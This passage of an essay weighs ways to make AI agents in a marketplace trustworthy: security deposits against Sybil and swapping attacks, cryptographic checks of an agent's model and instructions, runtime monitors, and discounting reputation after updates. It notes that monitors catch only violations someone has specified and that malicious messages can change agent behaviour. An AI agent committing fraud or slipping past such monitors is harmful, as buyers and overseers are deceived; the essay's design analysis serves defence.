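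A deposit gives an agent something to lose, even if it has no track record and whatever model it runs. Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. That objection has little force if the aim is to deter fraud, but a buyer can't tell from a deposit whether an honest agent is competent.

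Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees because a fee doesn't require a central authority to judge anyone's behaviour. A panel of agents could judge instead, but it would face the bribery problem described earlier, with the deposit at stake.

An attacker can also split a deposit between several identities, then attack with some of them and keep the others out of it, or attack with many at once. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025) prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both kinds of attack in restaking networks, where blockchain participants take on extra duties and can lose part of their deposits for misconduct. The result doesn't automatically apply to a marketplace for agents, where the gains from fraud and the connections between participants differ, but designers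 should test a deposit rule against both kinds of attack.

### Verifying the agent instead

Hu and colleagues propose relying on direct checks. Cryptographic methods could prove which model, instructions and tools an agent is using, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Software would monitor the agent as it works and stop it if it broke its declared rules.

Resetting an agent's reputation whenever it changes would prevent swapping attacks, but honest agents that update often would remain newcomers permanently. We can estimate the resulting loss by treating each update as a new arrival in Friedman and Resnick's model. If agents change every ten rounds on average, dues reduce the average payoff by about 5%. If they change every four rounds, the loss is 14%, and established agents must defect against 76% of the newcomers they meet. Ignoring minor changes would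 reduce this loss, but changing a single sentence in an agent's instructions can matter more than updating its model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved how to decide which changes should trigger a reset.

A buyer also can't tell from an agent's configuration how it will behave, because an agent with the same model and instructions can respond differently to a new situation or a malicious message. Monitoring can catch bad behaviour only if somebody has specified what counts as a violation and the software can recognise it in time. Checking the result works better for some tasks. A buyer can test code before paying for it, so the programmer's reputation matters less. Financial advice is harder to check because it may take years to find out whether it was any good.

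When a configuration check detects a change in an agent, a reputation system can discount the agent's old record instead of erasing it. Suppose an agent has 80 good reports and 20 bad ones, for a beta score of 0.79 with a spread of 0.04. If the system cuts each old report to a tenth of its weight after a major update, the score falls only to 0.75, but the spread triples to 0.12. Buyers can then limit what they entrust to the agent until new reports arrive, while the operator keeps a full record of how earlier versions behaved.
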